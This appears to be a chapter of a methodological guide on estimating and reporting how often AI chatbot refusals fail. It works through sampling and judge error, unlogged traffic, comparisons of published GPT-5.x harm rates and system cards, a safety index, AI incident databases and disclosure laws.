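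## Reporting an estimate and checking a published one

An estimated failure rate can be wrong because the sampled turns were unrepresentative by chance, some labels were wrong, or some attempts never reached the log. Readers can judge the estimate only if the operator reports how much each of these could affect it. The same information helps in checking other published figures, which are often less comparable than they look.

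### Reporting the 14% in layers

In the invented service, the sample of 22,000 turns gave a failure rate of 14% per attempt. Suppose experts identified the attempts correctly and a judge labelled the outcomes. The operator tested the judge on 100 known failures and 500 other attempts and found a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The range around the 14% estimate widens as the operator allows for more sources of error.

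| What the range allows for | Failure rate per attempt | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the choice of turns | 9% to 19% | Labelling more low-score turns |
| Also the judge's errors | 8% to 20% | Also testing the judge on more known cases |
| Also unlogged attempts, if they are 20% of the total | 7% to 36% | Reading some of the missing traffic |

Unlike the rest, the extra width in the last row comes from allowing for refusals to fail on none or all of the unlogged attempts. The log contains no evidence that either value is more likely than the other.

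To merge everything into one figure, the operator would have to assume how likely each possible failure rate among unlogged attempts is. If it treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its best estimate would rise from 14% to 21% without any new data. If it assumed that refusals fail equally often on logged and unlogged attempts, the estimate would stay at 14% and the range would look much narrower. A reader who saw only the merged figure couldn't tell which assumption produced it.

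Merging the two ranges also hides how far further work could narrow each one. Ten times as many labels of every kind would narrow the 8–20% range to about 12–16%, but the range that allows for unlogged attempts would still run from about 10% to 33%.

The operator could therefore write that refusals failed on an estimated 14% of logged attempts (95% interval 8% to 20%), and that the rate across all attempts is between 7% and 36% if a fifth of them weren't logged. It should add that neither range covers attempts whose purpose isn't clear from the conversation.

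### What a report has to state

The table lists what readers need to know about any published rate, with entries for the invented service and for the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic.

| Item | Invented service | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | The policy of March 1, unchanged all month | A short description of each category |
| Unit | One response, as the user saw it | The last assistant turn of a conversation |
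| Denominator | Attempts (estimated at 31,980) | All turns |
| Period | March | March 12 to 26, 2026 |
| Included traffic | All logged chats, with filters on | "Thinking" models only, for users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models |
| Sampling probabilities | 1 in 50 for high-score turns, 1 in 495 for low-score turns | Equal for all eligible turns |
| Judge accuracy | Caught 90 of 100 failures, wrongly flagged 10 of 500 other attempts | Validated earlier, but the study gives no error rates |
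| Exclusions | Customers with zero data retention, an estimated 20% of attempts | Temporary, business, API, coding-agent and employee traffic, and chats with files |
| Analyses fixed in advance | One overall rate, calculated once at the end of the month | Categories, period, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests |

The operator should also publish the counts behind the rate. For the invented service, three of the 63 observed failures account for a third of the estimated total, and a reader who knows this will treat the interval as rough.

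If an operator fixes its analysis in advance, it can't wait for the results and then choose the period or definition that makes its safeguards look best. Williams and colleagues revised their publicly registered forecasts but, as readers can see, kept the same categories, period, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests.

### What a rise in harassment can mean

In the same study, harassment rose from 56.0 per 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 to 63.4 under GPT-5.4. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, so the two rates are based on roughly 112 and 444 flagged turns. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 per 100,000 to a rise of about 19, so the whole increase could be due to which conversations happened to be sampled.

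Even if the increase were certain, it would not show that refusals had become weaker, because the study has no count of attempts. The same two rates could have very different explanations, depending on how many attempts were made.

| Invented explanation | Attempts per 100,000 turns | Failure rate per attempt | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 20% | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 refuses less reliably | 280 | 22.6% | 63.4 |
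| GPT-5.4 receives more attempts | 317 | 20% | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.4 refuses better but receives many more attempts | 352 | 18% | 63.4 |

The rate for hate rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns between the same two models. The interval for the increase runs from about 14 to 29, so the change is far too large to be sampling error. But more attempts or a change in the kinds of request could still explain it.

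The missing error rates also matter. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 turn in 2,000 for harassment, false positives would add 50 per 100,000 to both harassment rates. The true rates would then be about 6 and 13, so the apparent 13% rise would be more than a doubling.

The conversations also come from different times of year, when people may ask for different things. The GPT-5.2 conversations span the seven weeks from the model's release in December, including the winter holidays, while the GPT-5.4 conversations come from two weeks in March.

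Some of the published categories aren't about refusals. Emotional reliance, for example, covers responses that encourage harmful dependency on the assistant, and it rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 turns between the two models. A user may never have asked for such a response, so there may have been no request to refuse. Adding such categories together would not give a rate of refusal failures, even with perfect labels.

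### Comparing denominators before numbers

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measurement is valid. They draw an analogy to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, which would be unacceptable however many patients took part.

This kind of mistake is easy to make with published figures on self-harm. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Williams and colleagues found 3.7 unsafe self-harm responses per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. Dividing 3.7 per 100,000 by 0.15% gives 2.5%, but this is not a failure rate for these conversations, because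 it divides a share of turns by a share of users. To convert one into the other, a reader would need to know how many turns each group of users produces.

Two estimates with the same denominator may still not be comparable if the method has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, forecast harassment in about 0.056% of turns, or 56 per 100,000. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, forecast 8.6 per 100,000. The cards seem to show that harassment fell by 85%.

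Most of the apparent drop probably comes from changes that OpenAI made to its replay system between the two cards. In the July card, when OpenAI replayed conversations through both models with the same system, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of forbidden content for both on average, and harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly. The April forecasts also describe the model without its other safeguards, and OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower.

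In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the card's measurements are incompatible with earlier cards, but welcomes the move from difficult prompts toward production traffic. The card for the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, continued that move only in part. OpenAI published replay results for coding agents, but the card's section on forbidden content gives scores on difficult prompts and no production rates, so readers can't use that section to extend the series of harassment forecasts to Astra.

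Whenever an operator changes its method, it can avoid such breaks by applying the old and new methods once to the same sample. If the old method gives 56 and the new one gives 9, readers know how much of any later difference is due to the change in method.

### Indexes built on test prompts

On December 1, 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that ranks models by how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines four public sets of tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, because the right response depends heavily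 on context.

The index score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate. Averaging the two stops a model that refuses everything from coming first, but it also means that models with the same score can have very different failure rates. Suppose the refusal rate counts twice as much as the answer rate. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92. A model with 92% on both also scores 92, but it fails to refuse 8% of harmful requests, four times as many as the first model.

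Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker could do with each. But a proprietary model's score can partly reflect its developer's filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model. A company that adds its own filters to an open-weight model could have a much lower failure rate than the index suggests.

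The index uses the same tests for every model, so it is useful for choosing between them. But as with any test, the company chose the mix of requests, so a 98% refusal rate doesn't mean that refusals fail on 2% of attempts in any given service.

Estimating real harm from test results requires a separate model of who would misuse the system and how. In the approach that the AI Security Institute describes, a developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then enters the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how far that effort would deter real misuse. The uplift model also needs evidence that a refusal score doesn't provide, about the system's dangerous capabilities and the people who might exploit them.

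### Incident counts as evidence

Public databases of AI incidents record harm that someone noticed and reported. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, relies on voluntary submissions. MIT publishes a timeline based on it and warns of sampling bias. Two papers presented at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML tested what can be inferred from counts of reported incidents.

The *Pragmatic classification framework* tries to separate changes in harm from changes in use. Its main example concerns how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support. A language model found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Its estimate of the number of harmful instances behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the 2025 entries described whole groups of users or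 chatbots. In a second database, removing duplicates and general articles left one case with one harmful instance in 2024, and three cases with four harmful instances in 2025. The measured increase was therefore fourfold, sixfold or several thousandfold, depending on the database and on whether one counts entries or instances.

The paper then estimates the number of relevant conversations from ChatGPT's weekly user numbers, its share of web traffic to chatbots, the share of its users in the United States, and OpenAI's figure of 0.15%.

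| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, total harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, but harm per conversation fell. Allowing for considerable error in its figures, the paper estimates a 59% probability that use rose and harm per conversation fell.

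However, the paper took these shares from OpenAI's tests, which measured the proportions of undesired responses in "challenging" self-harm conversations, and applied them to all self-harm conversations with all chatbots. Since difficult conversations produce more failures than ordinary ones, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably much too high. The estimated fall from 60% to 33% mostly restates an improvement in OpenAI's test scores, because the paper used the same user numbers to estimate harmful conversations and all conversations.

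Deliberate misuse is even harder for outsiders to track. The paper could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported. An operator can at least search its log for refused attempts, which are the equivalent of those failed attacks.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025 with California's mandatory collision reports, a check that is rarely possible for an incident database. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles driven each year.

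The monthly counts in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also used each record to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

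Some of that disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put them in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that the method never assigned to the mandatory record. The database also never had more than four incidents in a month, too few to track anything closely, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. But empty months and low counts are normal in incident databases, and a reader who relied on the news-based one would have missed three of the five abrupt changes that a statistical method found in the mandatory collision reports.

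A comparison of incidents has to account for use, such as miles driven, because the count and the rate can suggest different conclusions. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was almost flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to decline. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

Deepfakes had no mandatory record to check against. Reported incidents surged in 2023, but after Abraham and colleagues adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, the main shift appeared in March 2022. They measured availability by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, which is a weak proxy for how many deepfakes people made. The adjusted date is therefore uncertain, although it held up when they varied their model's settings.

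An operator's log avoids many of these problems because it records use whether or not the news covers it. Incident counts are still useful for finding harms the operator didn't think to look for.

### Duties to disclose

The *Pragmatic classification framework* also summarises the reporting duties that governments had adopted by May 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
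| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few frontier developers | Much the same as in California |

None of the laws, as the paper summarizes them, would require an operator to publish how often its refusals fail. They concern individual incidents, and a refusal failure that leads to no known serious harm would seldom qualify, even if the service produced thousands like it. The reports go to authorities, which don't have to consolidate the European reports or share them with the public. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either.

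Other European provisions come closer to requiring a measured rate. The AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI call on providers to collect and analyse data about their systems in use. Neither prescribes a method, so two developers could both comply while using different denominators, judges and exclusions.
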